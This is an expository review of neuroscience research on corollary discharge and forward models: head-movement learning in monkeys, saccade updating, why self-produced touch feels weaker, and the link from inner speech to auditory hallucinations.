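Brooks and colleagues asked what happens when a familiar command suddenly has a different result. They recorded from the *rostral fastigial nucleus* of two rhesus monkeys. This nucleus is one of the cell clusters through which the cerebellum sends its output. The monkeys turned their heads back and forth between two targets 50 degrees apart to earn juice.

1. Each monkey made at least 20 normal movements.
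2. A motor then began to resist the head with a force proportional to its speed. The experimenters had set it to roughly halve the peak speed at first.
3. The monkey made more than 60 movements against this load and learned to push harder.
4. Late in the learning phase, the motor occasionally switched off for a single "catch" trial, without warning.
5. Finally, the motor stayed off and the monkey had to unlearn its extra effort.

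The speeds below come from one session. The sensitivities are averages over 21 neurons in the cerebellar nucleus and 20 in the vestibular nuclei.

| Stage | Peak head speed (degrees per second) | Sensitivity, cerebellar nucleus | Sensitivity, vestibular nuclei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive rotation | similar to active | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Active, before the load | 173 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Load on, first five movements | 64 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
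| Load on, movements 46 to 50 | 161 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Catch trials | 281 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Load off for good, first movements | 274 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Load off for good, late | near normal | 0.05 | 0.05 |

As soon as the load came on, the neurons responded to the monkey's own movement about as strongly as to passive rotation. Over the next 40 to 50 movements, the response shrank to its usual size. In exponential curves fitted by Brooks and colleagues, the neurons' sensitivity fell with a time constant of 24 movements, so about 37% of the excess remained after 24 movements and about 12% after 50. The head's speed recovered with a time constant of 34 movements, which was not significantly different. Unlearning was faster, with time constants of 16 movements for the neurons and 21 for head speed.

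Other neurons in the same nucleus, which respond to motion of the body rather than the head, did not change at any stage, so the load did not make the whole nucleus more excitable. The monkeys did not learn faster when they repeated the procedure on the same day, although they may already have gained any such advantage during earlier training.

The catch trials are the most informative part because their prediction error has the opposite sign from the error under the new load. The head moved more slowly than expected under the load and faster than expected on catch trials. A comparator that subtracted the prediction would therefore give opposite outputs. On the first loaded movements, its output would be 64 - 173 = -109 degrees per second, and the neuron should respond as if the head had turned the other way. On a catch trial, its output would be roughly 281 - 161 = +120. The real neurons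 responded in their normal direction both times, at nearly full sensitivity to the whole movement and not only to the unexpected part. At 0.33 spikes per degree, the catch trial adds about 93 spikes per second, whereas the unexpected part alone would add about 40.

*Prediction signals in the cerebellum*, a review, treats the result as strong evidence that cerebellar output can reflect a prediction error, and notes that there had been little direct evidence outside simple tasks such as eyelid conditioning. That seems right if "reflect" is read loosely, since Brooks and colleagues write that the neurons do not explicitly encode the difference between expected and actual input. Instead, the size of the mismatch appears to control how much of the sensory signal gets through. When the prediction fails, the system stops subtracting it and passes on nearly the whole signal. This is useful during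 a slip on ice, when the postural reflexes need an accurate signal of head motion, but the output no longer shows how much of that motion the monkey caused.

### Where the cancellation signal comes from

The 2015 experiment recorded the result of a comparison but did not find the source of the prediction. Zobeiri and Cullen looked for it upstream, in the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum's surface, which inhibit both the fastigial and the vestibular nuclei. They recorded from 63 of these cells in two monkeys and again blocked some head turns without warning. This time the command alone had an effect, and about 80% of the cells they tested changed their firing during an attempted turn in at least one direction. On average, the change began about 20 milliseconds before the attempt, too early for sensory feedback to have caused it.

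The Purkinje cells also responded over 80% less to active than to passive motion. They are inhibitory, so a weaker response from them should mean less suppression in their targets. But about 40% of the cells also reversed direction during active movement, firing less where they had fired more during passive movement, or the other way round. Zobeiri and Cullen fitted a model in which one target neuron adds up the weighted output of many Purkinje cells. About 40 cells were enough to reproduce both the suppression during active turns and the lack of response to a blocked turn. If the cells had only weakened, without reversing, the model would have needed more than 200.

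This makes the Purkinje cells a likely source, but the evidence is weaker than for the cricket's interneuron. Nobody activated or silenced the Purkinje cells in this experiment, and the weights come from a fit to recorded responses. The experiment also involved no learning, so it doesn't explain how the weights change when the head becomes harder to move.

Suppressing a signal about the head's motion might seem to leave the monkey unaware that its head is moving. *A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox* offers a way out. It models the computation as a *Kalman filter*, an algorithm engineers use to track moving objects with imperfect sensors. The filter keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement:

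estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement - prediction)

*K* is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that increases with the reliability of the measurement. If the prediction is right, the bracketed term is zero and the estimate equals the prediction. On this account, neurons that go quiet during a voluntary turn carry the correction, while the prediction still represents the turn. A copy of the command can then both remove expected input and supply the estimate itself. In the eye movement system, the copy supplies the estimate without removing expected input.

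### A pathway for eye movements

People and monkeys shift their gaze about twice a second with rapid jumps called *saccades*. Each saccade changes where objects are relative to the eyes, so the brain has to take it into account when guiding the hand or eyes to an object seen a moment earlier.

Sommer and Wurtz (2002), in *A pathway in primate brain for internal monitoring of movements*, tested a route that might carry the necessary signal. It starts in the *superior colliculus*, the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum, where Sperry had placed his corollary discharge. The colliculus sends saccade commands down towards the eye muscles, but this route runs up through the mediodorsal nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the *frontal eye field*, an area of the cortex that helps to plan saccades.

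Proving that such a route carries a copy is hard because a copy and a command should look the same in electrode recordings. Sommer and Wurtz (2008), in *Brain Circuits for the Internal Monitoring of Movements*, set out four requirements. First, the signal must come from an area that generates movement but travel away from the muscles. Second, it must precede the movement and indicate its timing and direction. Third, silencing it must leave simple movements intact. Fourth, silencing it must disrupt a task that depends on knowing what movement one has just made. About three quarters of the relay neurons in the thalamus became more active just before a saccade, mostly for a limited range of sizes and directions, which met the second requirement.

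For the last two, Sommer and Wurtz used a two-step task. A monkey looks straight ahead in the dark. One target flashes, say, 10 degrees to the right, and then another flashes 10 degrees above the first. Both are gone before the eyes move. The monkey has to look at the first location and then at the second, without seeing either. Seen from the starting point, the second target was 10 degrees right and 10 up. After the first saccade it is 0 right and 10 up:

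(10, 10) - (10, 0) = (0, 10)

The second term is the saccade the monkey has just made, and no visual cue reveals it. Without a record of that saccade, the brain would use the old coordinates and send the eyes up and to the right, and they would land 10 degrees to the right of the target.

In *What the brain stem tells the frontal cortex. II*, Sommer and Wurtz (2004) describe injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nerve cells, into the relay in the thalamus. Single saccades kept their accuracy and speed. In the two-step task, the second saccade shifted on average in the direction that a missing record would produce, but by only 19% of the shift expected from a total loss. In the example, the eyes would land 1.9 degrees too far right instead of 10.

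The other deficit was larger. A monkey's first saccade doesn't always land in the same place, and the second normally makes up for the difference. The monkeys corrected for 97% of this variation before the injection, but only 39% during inactivation. Both deficits appeared only when the first saccade went to the side opposite the injection, the side the silenced neurons represent. Reaction times and overall performance worsened for both sides, so the one-sided errors are the better evidence for a lost copy.

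The monkeys thus lost only part of the information, and Sommer and Wurtz give two possible reasons. The drug may have missed some of the relay neurons, or other pathways may carry copies. By 2008 nobody had tested either explanation. The second is plausible, since corollary discharges can branch off at many levels. More recent anatomy, summarised in *Ascending and descending motor pathways converge in the centrolateral nucleus* (2026), supports it. Some cells in the colliculus that start turns of the head and body have axons with one branch going down to the brainstem and spinal cord and another going up to the thalamus.

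The gap between the two deficits suggests a possibility that Sommer and Wurtz did not test. A brain with no record of a particular saccade could still assume that the eyes had landed on the first target, as they usually do. That assumption would keep the average nearly right but leave the variation between trials uncorrected. An experimenter who looked only at the average could have concluded that the pathway hardly mattered.

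Stretch receptors in the eye muscles might also signal eye position to the brain, but they seem to contribute very little from one saccade to the next. When experimenters electrically stimulated the nerve cells that drive the eye muscles, just as a monkey was about to look at a target, the eyes moved and the monkey failed to compensate. When they stimulated the colliculus instead, the next saccade compensated fully for the movement, even after surgeons had cut the nerves from the receptors. The monkey had planned neither movement, so compensation depended on whether the command started high enough in the system to generate a copy.

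### Updating without cancelling

The subtraction in the two-step task applies to coordinates, so it changes the target's remembered location without weakening the memory. Sommer and Wurtz (2008) found no support for cancellation in this pathway, so its corollary discharge is not an efference copy in the narrow sense. Some visual neurons do respond less during saccades, probably because another corollary discharge simply suppresses them.

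A visual neuron normally responds to light in one patch of the visual field, its *receptive field*, which moves with the eyes. Some visual neurons use the copy to respond to the place where their receptive field will be after a saccade. In an area of the parietal cortex, neurons usually respond 70 milliseconds after a stimulus enters their receptive field. Fukutomi and Carlson recount that when a saccade was about to bring a stimulus into the receptive field, some of these neurons began to respond 80 milliseconds before the eyes moved.

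Neurons in the frontal eye field also start responding, before a saccade, to stimuli at the place where their receptive field will be after it. The receptive field jumps there without passing through the points in between, as expected if the copy specifies only the size and direction of the saccade. Silencing the relay in the thalamus cut this early response by about half for saccades to the opposite side but did not change the neurons' response to stimuli in their ordinary receptive field. Sommer and Wurtz propose that the jump lets a neuron sample the same spot in the world before and after a saccade. If the two samples agree, the spot has not changed. The copy would then determine which location the neuron samples, and the comparison would be between two visual signals.

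In 2008 it was still unknown whether the pathway affects what a monkey perceives. Sommer and Wurtz predicted that a monkey without it would see stationary objects move. Researchers later trained two macaques to look at a target 8 degrees away and shifted the target by up to 2 degrees during the saccade. The monkeys moved a bar to report the direction of the shift. When a monkey reports a shift of a given size as forward and backward equally often, that shift indicates where it believes the target was before the saccade, and so how far it believes its eyes have moved. This value is normally close to zero, but it changed after muscimol injections into the same relay, so the monkeys misjudged where their eyes were pointing. In one session the error occurred mainly for saccades towards the injected side, where the two-step task had shown no deficit, so the roles of the two sides may be less distinct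 than the earlier experiments implied.

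## Why people cannot tickle themselves

People usually perceive a touch as weaker when they cause it themselves. Psychologists call this *sensory attenuation*, and it is probably one reason why people cannot tickle themselves. *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* (Kilteni and Ehrsson, 2022) cites earlier measurements in which 315 of 322 people showed attenuation. The usual explanation is a forward model, like the one that seems to reduce the response of a monkey's balance neurons during a voluntary head turn. Human volunteers can say which of two touches felt stronger, so experimenters can test how the forward model affects perception.

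### From the command to a weaker touch

The neuroscientists Daniel Wolpert, Chris Miall, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Chris Frith developed this explanation in the 1990s. When someone strokes their left palm with their right hand, a copy of the command to the right hand goes to a forward model, probably in the cerebellum. The forward model predicts where and when the left palm will feel a touch, and the brain compares this prediction with the signal from the palm. The better the match, the weaker the touch feels, so a touch that the model didn't predict keeps its full strength.

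The account doesn't specify how a match between the predicted and actual touch weakens the sensation. The brain could subtract the prediction from the signal, as the mormyrid does. Or it could reduce the whole signal when the prediction matches and leave it unchanged otherwise, which is closer to what the monkey's neurons did.

### Delaying and rotating a tickle

In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999), volunteers moved one robot's arm with their left hand while a second robot stroked their right palm. In other trials, the second robot produced the touch by itself. Volunteers rated the touch they had produced as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the touch the robot produced by itself.

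The experimenters then varied the timing and direction of the touch relative to the movement, and *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) reports the results. When the second robot lagged behind the first by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, the tickliness rating rose progressively between 0 and 200 milliseconds. When the foam moved at an angle of 30, 60 or 90 degrees to the hand's direction, the rating rose progressively up to 90 degrees. The left hand always made the same movement and the right palm always received the same stimulus, so a general damping of touch during movement cannot explain the differences.

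Blakemore and her colleagues proposed that tickliness is proportional to the prediction error. If the expected and actual strokes both have length 1 and differ in direction by an angle θ, the error is 2 sin(θ/2), which is 0.52 at 30 degrees, 1 at 60 and 1.41 at 90. These errors increase with rotation, as the ratings do. But a stroke from another person, with no prediction to subtract, leaves an error of only 1. If tickliness were proportional to this difference, one's own stroke would feel more ticklish than the other person's once the rotation passed 60 degrees. This problem doesn't arise if a mismatch merely switches the attenuation off.

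Blakemore and her co-workers also scanned six people while a piece of foam on a rod stroked their left palm. Either the volunteer or an experimenter moved the rod. The secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, was less active when people stroked themselves. Part of the cerebellum was less active when a movement produced a touch than when the same movement produced none. Activity in the cerebellum was correlated with activity in the touch areas, but only when the touch was self-produced. This fits the idea that the cerebellum supplies the prediction, though a correlation in six people can't show which area influences which.

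*Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch* (Job, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of the magnetic fields of 24 people's brains. Coupling between the cerebellum and the touch areas was stronger before the self-touch arrived, so it can't be a reaction to the touch.

### Pressing harder than one was pressed

When two children hit each other in turn, both often insist that the other hit harder. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues tested whether both could be reporting what they really felt. Six pairs of adults sat with their left index fingers under small levers. A motor pressed one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram letter. That person then pressed the partner's finger, and the two took turns, each instructed to match the force they had just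 felt. Neither knew what instructions the other had received. The force grew by an average of 38% per turn. After eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times its starting value.

Twelve other people did the task alone. A motor pressed on the left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and they had to reproduce that force. When they pressed on the finger through the lever with their right hand, they consistently pressed too hard. When they controlled the motor with a joystick, they were much more accurate. The line relating reproduced force to original force started 0.53 newtons higher and was 49% steeper for direct pressing than for the joystick. If the joystick matches had been perfect, people would have reproduced a force of 1 newton as about 2 newtons when pressing directly. Researchers have since used the task with people who have schizophrenia.

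The volunteers knew they were causing the force in both conditions, but the sensation was much weaker only when they pressed directly. As with the monkey that steered its own rotation, the body's usual link between a movement and its result seems to matter more than knowing that one is the cause.

Researchers can't tell from average responses whether the brain subtracts or divides, because subtracting a fixed share of a force gives the same result as dividing the force by a constant. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* instead uses the variability of people's responses to argue that the brain divides the signal by a noisy prediction. On this account, responses to self-touch vary more than responses to external touch because the noise in the prediction adds to the noise in the signal.

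### A contact that failed to occur

The brain might also identify a touch as self-produced only after registering it. It could register a tap on the left finger, detect that the right finger felt a contact at the same moment, and only then reduce how strong the tap feels. Later events do affect perception in some illusions. For example, quick taps on the hand seem to hop up the arm if more taps follow near the elbow.

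In *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006) tested this possibility by removing the contact. Ten volunteers tapped with their right index finger on a sensor just above their left one, and a motor immediately tapped the left finger with 2.7 newtons. A second tap of varying strength followed, and the volunteers judged which was harder. In one sixth of the trials, the experimenters had secretly moved the sensor so that the right finger hit nothing, but the motor still tapped the left finger when contact should have occurred. In another sixth of the trials, the motor's tap came half a second late.

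| Trial | Right finger | Tap on left finger | Felt strength, as a share of actual strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | hits the sensor | immediate | 0.71 |
| Sensor secretly moved | meets only air | at the time of the expected contact | 0.73 |
| Delay | hits the sensor | 500 milliseconds late | 0.95 |

The 2.7-newton tap felt like about 1.9 newtons with contact and 2.0 without, a difference well within chance. If the brain had waited for evidence from the right finger, the tap without contact should have felt nearly as strong as in the delay trials. The group was small, and only seven of the ten participants showed a clear reduction on contact trials, but six of those seven also showed it when the contact failed.

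A second group of ten made the same movement but never touched a sensor. In 250 trials each, the tap came whenever the right finger passed the same point in the air. The movement predicted the tap perfectly, but the tap felt no weaker than a delayed one. A mormyrid would have learned to cancel such a stimulus within minutes. Bays and colleagues add that these fish will even cancel an electric stimulus that follows when an experimenter bends their tail. In humans, a touch seems to feel weaker only when the person expects two parts of the body to meet.

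This result also complicates the comparison step. The right finger did not feel the contact it should have, which was a clear mismatch, but the attenuation on the left finger remained. The monkey's neurons, by contrast, needed matching feedback from the neck. Either the brain compares only what the left finger feels, or the attenuation begins before any feedback arrives.

People can relearn when to expect the feeling of their own touch. In one experiment in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, volunteers compared an immediate self-generated touch with one delayed by 150 milliseconds and said which was more ticklish. After a period in which their touches always arrived late, they chose the delayed touch less often. *Dynamic changes in somatosensory and cerebellar activity mediate temporal recalibration of self-touch* describes a similar change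 in the brain. After hundreds of touches with a 100-millisecond delay, the secondary somatosensory cortex no longer responded less to self-touch.

### Specific prediction or general damping

Touches also feel different on a moving limb, whoever causes them. Researchers call this *gating*, and many have treated it as the same as attenuation. Kilteni and Ehrsson measured both on the same finger. A motor tapped the left index finger of 24 volunteers with a force of 2 newtons, then again with 1 to 3 newtons. During the first tap, the left arm either rested or slid forward. The motor delivered that tap either by itself or when the volunteer tapped a sensor with the right hand.

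Kilteni and Ehrsson calculated two values from the answers. The *point of subjective equality* is the strength at which the second tap felt as strong as the first, so it measures how strong the first one felt. The *just noticeable difference* is the smallest difference that people could reliably detect. Compared with an external tap on a resting arm, the average changes were roughly as follows:

| First tap | Felt strength | Just noticeable difference |
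|---|---|---|
| Self-produced, arm at rest | fell by 0.25 newtons | no significant change |
| External, arm moving | fell by 0.08 newtons | rose by 0.06 newtons |

When volunteers tapped their own moving finger, the effects of attenuation and gating added up. Attenuation thus depends on who causes the touch, whereas gating depends mainly on whether the touched limb is moving, and occurs even when somebody else moves it. Delaying the touch by 100 milliseconds substantially reduces attenuation, but gating can begin hundreds of milliseconds before a movement. Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021) found in *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch* that attenuation is also precise enough to distinguish neighbouring fingers.

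These differences count against *active inference*, a rival to the forward model. In this theory of how the brain produces movement, the brain predicts how the limb will feel once it has moved, and the body then moves to match the prediction. To allow this, the brain temporarily gives less weight to sensory signals that the limb is still. Kilteni and Ehrsson accept that this could explain gating. But active inference doesn't explain why touch should weaken on a hand that isn't going to move, or why one's own touch should weaken more than someone else's.

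Gating and attenuation may be less distinct than their experiment suggests. *Phantom touch illusion, an unexpected phenomenological effect of tactile gating* describes work by Fuehrer and colleagues in which gating was stronger for predictable touches, though it also occurred for unpredictable ones. Kilteni and Ehrsson suspect that some studies of reaching have measured a mixture of the two effects. As a hand nears an object, its movement causes gating, and the brain's expectation of contact causes attenuation.

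Thomas, Yon and colleagues (2021) argued in *Action Enhances Predicted Touch* that prediction strengthens a touch rather than weakening it. They found the usual weakening when both fingers felt a touch, but when they removed the touch on the moving finger, the tap on the other finger felt stronger. They attributed the weakening in earlier experiments to touching both hands at once.

Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, replied with three preregistered experiments. In the first, 30 people triggered a tap on the left finger by moving the right one, with or without contact. They also received taps while both hands rested. The tap felt weaker than at rest when the movement involved contact, and about the same as at rest when it did not.

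In their second experiment, Job and Kilteni traced the apparent strengthening to the baseline that Thomas and colleagues had used, which was touch felt while people held back a prepared movement. Such touches felt weaker than touches at rest, which made the no-contact touches seem strong by comparison. In the third experiment, self-produced touch felt weaker whether or not the two hands met, so touching both hands at once can't be the whole cause.

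One of Thomas and colleagues' results is harder to dismiss this way, because the expected touch felt stronger even when both of the conditions being compared involved a movement. In a response to reviewers published with *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, Job and Kilteni argue that this touch was more like an external touch than a self-produced one. If so, the two groups were partly studying different things. Expecting that a touch is likely may make it feel stronger, even though expecting to touch one's own body makes the touch feel weaker.

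### A weaker sensation or a different answer

A lower point of subjective equality can mean that a tap feels weaker, or only that people are more willing to call it the weaker one. The force-matching task partly avoids this ambiguity because people adjust a force instead of choosing between two answers. The reduced activity in the touch areas also suggests that the effect is not limited to how people answer.

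Whether people lose information about their own touch is a separate question. Kilteni and Ehrsson found no change in the just noticeable difference, but the self-produced tap was always 2 newtons. Their result therefore shows that the tap's felt strength did not become noticeably more variable, but not that people can tell two self-produced taps apart as well as two external ones. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the extra variability in self-touch that the division account is meant to explain, though the tasks differ.

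There is a more direct test for hearing. *Self-generation and sound intensity interactively modulate perceptual bias, but not perceptual sensitivity* (Paraskevoudi and SanMiguel, 2021) reports that 28 people detected faint tones equally well whether they or a computer had triggered them. When they compared the loudness of two tones, their own tone seemed softer than an external one at 74 decibels, but louder at only 5 decibels above their hearing threshold. The just noticeable difference didn't change at either level, so pressing the button altered how loud a tone seemed without measurably altering how well people heard it. A forward model that only removes expected input can't explain why the faint tones seemed louder.

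Johnen and Zimmermann (2025), in *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences*, offer an explanation that covers both directions. They suggest that when people can predict the moment of a sound, their estimate of its loudness moves towards the average level of recent sounds:

estimate = *w* × actual level + (1 - *w*) × average level

With a weight *w* of 0.9 on a tone's actual loudness and 0.1 on an average of 60 decibels, an 80-decibel tone would seem like 78 decibels and a 40-decibel tone like 42. In experiments with 330 people, estimates shifted towards the middle about twice as strongly when people triggered a tone themselves as when it came at an unpredictable moment. But a visual cue that announced the tone had about the same effect as a key press, so a copy of the motor command seems unnecessary for this shift. When 80% of the tones were loud, the rare quiet ones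 seemed louder, and when 80% were quiet, the rare loud ones seemed softer.

This alternative is convincing for sounds triggered by a button, which have no natural connection to the movement of a finger, but less so for touch. In the force-matching task, a shift towards the average would have made weak forces feel stronger, but people pressed too hard whether the force was weak or strong. Knoetsch and Zimmermann also point out that a touch from another person still tickles when one can predict it. However, in a virtual-reality experiment, *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation* found weaker perception of self-produced sounds but not of self-produced touch. Virtual reality may not produce the expectation of real contact between two parts of the body.

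### Agents that do not subtract

The forward-model account treats self-caused input as something the brain has to filter out. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli*, asked whether a simple agent needs to filter it at all. They simulated a robot with two wheels, two light sensors and a controller of ten artificial neurons, on a flat plane with one lamp. Each motor also stimulated the light sensor on its own side:

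sensor reading = ½ × interference + ½ × light

The interference depended only on the motor's output, which the neurons inside the controller could access. A controller could therefore have predicted the interference and subtracted it.

Garner and Egbert used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly replaced the worse of two controllers with a slightly altered copy of the better one. Controllers scored higher if they brought the robot close to the lamp and kept it there. The first population evolved without interference. Its best robot backed past the lamp until the light suddenly hit its right sensor, drove forwards until the light was behind it, and repeated the cycle. Garner and Egbert then evolved descendants of this population with interference, for which they tried three different functions. The successful descendants tended to control the interference by regulating their own movements, rather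 than predicting it and subtracting it. Some depended on the interference to find the lamp.

People may also adjust their movements to preserve their sense of touch. Kilteni and Ehrsson note that people exploring a texture with their fingers move slowly and press lightly, and suggest that this keeps both gating and attenuation small.

The simulation shows that an agent can cope with self-caused input without a forward model, so good behaviour alone is poor evidence that an animal has one. The simulation is not evidence against the negative image in mormyrids, which physiologists have recorded directly. The robots also had an easy task because the lamp never moved. They never had to detect an outside event during their own movement, as a fruit fly does when the pattern around it shifts. Because evolution started from controllers that already worked, it may have favoured small adjustments over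 a new circuit for subtraction.

An agent that predicts its input may still not have learned which action causes which result. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the logic of the tickling experiments to test *world models*, networks that predict what an artificial agent will observe after an action. Blakemore and her co-workers had kept the movement the same and altered the timing or direction of the touch, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the observed result the same and altered the action given to the network. A wrong action should have produced a larger prediction error than the right one, but some wrong actions close to the right one produced a smaller error. One reason is that the next image usually looks much like the last, so a network can predict it well while almost ignoring the action.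 When Wang and colleagues added a training penalty for such cases, one model's success rate on a strict navigation test rose from 82% to 95.8%.

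## Speech, inner speech and hearing voices

The corollary discharges described so far all accompany commands to the body. Silent speech moves nothing and makes no sound, but if it also produces a corollary discharge, the brain may recognise its own thoughts in the same way as its own movements. A fault in this mechanism might then explain why some people with schizophrenia hear voices when nobody is speaking, or believe that somebody else has put thoughts into their minds.

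### Talking and listening

When a person hears a sound, electrodes on the scalp pick up a series of small voltage changes. One of them, the *N1*, is a dip about a tenth of a second after the sound begins, and is deeper for loud sounds than for soft ones. In the standard experiment, which Whitford and Ford describe, a volunteer says "ah" repeatedly and some minutes later listens to a recording of those sounds. The auditory cortex responds less during talking than during listening.

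The strength of this suppression depends on what speakers hear. In *Error-dependent modulation of speech-induced auditory suppression for pitch-shifted voice feedback*, Behroozmand and Larson (2011) altered the pitch at which 22 people heard their own voices as they vocalised. Changing the pitch reduced or eliminated the suppression. The cricket's interneuron, by contrast, inhibits hearing during a chirp whatever sound arrives, so human speech seems to involve a more specific prediction. In *Speech-induced suppression and vocal feedback sensitivity in human cortex*, Ozker, Yu and colleagues (2024) recorded from inside the skull and found that sites with stronger suppression also reacted more when speakers heard their own voice with a delay.

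Khalilian-Gourtani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Corollary Discharge Circuit in Human Speech*, looked for the source of the corollary discharge in eight patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients said the same 50 words in five tasks, such as repeating a word, reading it or naming a picture. The analysis used *Granger causality*, in which one signal Granger-causes another if its recent past improves predictions of the other. Just before the patients spoke, activity in the lower part of the speech motor cortex began to predict activity in the auditory cortex. This influence peaked on average 107.5 milliseconds before the first sound, with no significant difference between the tasks. It did not appear in three of the patients when they only listened.

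The auditory sites that received more of this influence were also more suppressed during speech, with a correlation of 0.43. That accounts for about 18% of the variation between sites, so other factors must matter too. Granger causality shows only that activity in one area helps predict activity in another, and nobody silenced the motor area to see whether the suppression would disappear, as Poulet and Hedwig did with the cricket's interneuron. The electrodes covered only the cortex, so the influence could also come from a deeper source. *Distributed feedforward and feedback cortical processing supports human speech production*, another study with electrodes inside the skull, found the strongest outgoing signals in the same motor region, but found them more widely spread than earlier work had assumed.

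### An imagined syllable and a heard one

Inner speech makes no sound and so causes no N1, which means experimenters can only test whether it changes the response to a real sound. If silently saying "ba" produces a prediction of "ba", it should weaken the response to an audible "ba" played at the same moment. The experimenter's syllable takes the place of the missing sound, much as Bell's stimulator replaced the electric organ of a silenced fish.

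Scott (2013), in *Corollary Discharge Provides the Sensory Content of Inner Speech*, tested this using an effect in which one speech sound can change how people hear the next. The effect weakened when people imagined speech that matched the first sound.

In *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017) measured the N1 and controlled the timing more tightly. Their 42 volunteers watched a line move across a screen for 3.75 seconds until it met a second, stationary line. At that moment, headphones played a man's voice saying "ba" or "bi". In some blocks of trials the volunteers silently said "ba" at the same moment, in others they silently said "bi", and in others they only listened. They could not predict which sound would play. Another 30 people did the task while speaking softly aloud.

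Each effect size below is the average difference between two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. For speech aloud, Whitford and colleagues first subtracted the brain activity that speaking produces.

| Comparison | Inner speech | Speech aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Matching syllable against non-matching | N1 smaller (0.39) | N1 smaller (0.45) |
| Matching syllable against listening only | N1 smaller (0.43) | N1 larger (0.40) |
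| Non-matching syllable against listening only | no significant difference (0.04) | N1 larger (0.63) |

The comparison between matching and non-matching syllables is the most informative because both came from the same blocks and the volunteers could not prepare for them differently. The effect, 0.39, is modest. If individual differences follow a normal distribution, about 65% of people showed a smaller N1 for the matching syllable.

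The comparison with listening is harder to interpret because speaking aloud made the N1 larger, whereas the talking experiments usually show a smaller one. Whitford and colleagues suggest that the loud male voice in the headphones differed so much from the volunteers' own soft speech that even the right syllable didn't match their prediction, and that inner speech may not predict the quality of a voice in such detail. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

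The suppression also depends on timing. It disappeared when the same group later played the sound a few hundred milliseconds before or after the inner syllable. This may explain why an earlier experiment by Tian and Poeppel, which gave people 2.4 seconds to imagine the syllable, found no difference between matching and non-matching sounds. Further samples, including the one in *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram*, have also shown the difference.

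Patel objected in 2022 that inner speech might not cause the smaller N1. Telling people to imagine "ba" could lead them to expect "ba", and expected sounds may produce a smaller N1. Whitford, Godwin and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression* (2026) by repeating the task without inner speech. Before each trial, 70 volunteers saw "ba", "bi" or "fo" on the screen and were told to remember it and then just listen. The N1 was slightly larger when the sound matched the cue, but did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers estimated a probability of about 3% that a matching cue reduced the N1 by at least half as much as matching inner speech had. But they did not ask the volunteers which sound they expected, and the inner-speech results came from a different group of people.

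This makes mere expectation an unlikely explanation, but doesn't show that the effect comes from a motor command. The volunteers were told to imagine moving the mouth and tongue, but some may have only recalled the sound of the syllable. Whitford and Ford point to a signal from the motor cortex that precedes inner speech. But when Chung and colleagues studied such preparation, a slow voltage change before the sound also appeared when people only listened. Whitford and colleagues think the change during listening reflected readiness for a cued moment. Such readiness could also contribute to the signal before inner speech.

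### From actions to thoughts

The psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg connected corollary discharge with disorders of thought in 1978, and Chris Frith, one of the researchers behind the forward-model account of touch, later developed the idea. Their argument has four steps:

1. Thinking is a kind of action. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson had already called it our most complex motor act.
2. The command for an action sends a copy, from which the brain predicts the sensory result and weakens its response to it.
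3. Inner speech therefore comes with a prediction that weakens the brain's response to it.
4. If the copy fails, the response keeps its full strength, and the person's own inner speech seems to come from somebody else.

Feinberg extended the mechanism to thinking because, as he argued in Psychiatric Times, evolution conserves successful mechanisms of motor control, and these also operate in thinking. The evidence that they do is reasonably good for thinking in words. Inner and overt speech activate many of the same brain areas, though inner speech usually leaves the primary motor cortex inactive, and children talk to themselves aloud before they do so silently. This evidence does not cover visual images or thoughts without words.

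In *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations*, Swiney and Sousa (2014) find a more basic problem in the third step. When a person speaks aloud, the brain can compare the predicted sound with the real one. In inner speech there is no real sound, only a representation of how the words would sound. But the forward model already produces such a representation as its prediction, so the brain would have to generate the same representation twice and compare the two.

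Langland-Hassan (2008), in *Fractured Phenomenologies*, avoids the duplication by suggesting that the brain works out what to filter from hearing without producing a full prediction of the sound. Swiney and Sousa reply that there is good evidence for full predictions in all the senses. On their own account, which resembles Scott's, inner speech is the prediction. The brain prepares a command to speak, keeps it from reaching the muscles, and lets the predicted sound become conscious. This fits the experiments with imagined syllables, in which the prediction of "ba" weakens the response to a real "ba" but nothing weakens the inner speech.

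The fourth step has to change, because there is no longer a cancellation that could fail. Swiney and Sousa suggest that a faulty prediction would make inner speech sound wrong, such as too loud, too fast or more like a real voice than usual. The speech would also differ from what the person intended to say, and so feel out of control. This agrees with what many patients report. They can often describe the age, gender and accent of the voices they hear, but most say their ordinary inner speech has no such qualities. The older account implies only that the speech should feel as if someone else had produced it.

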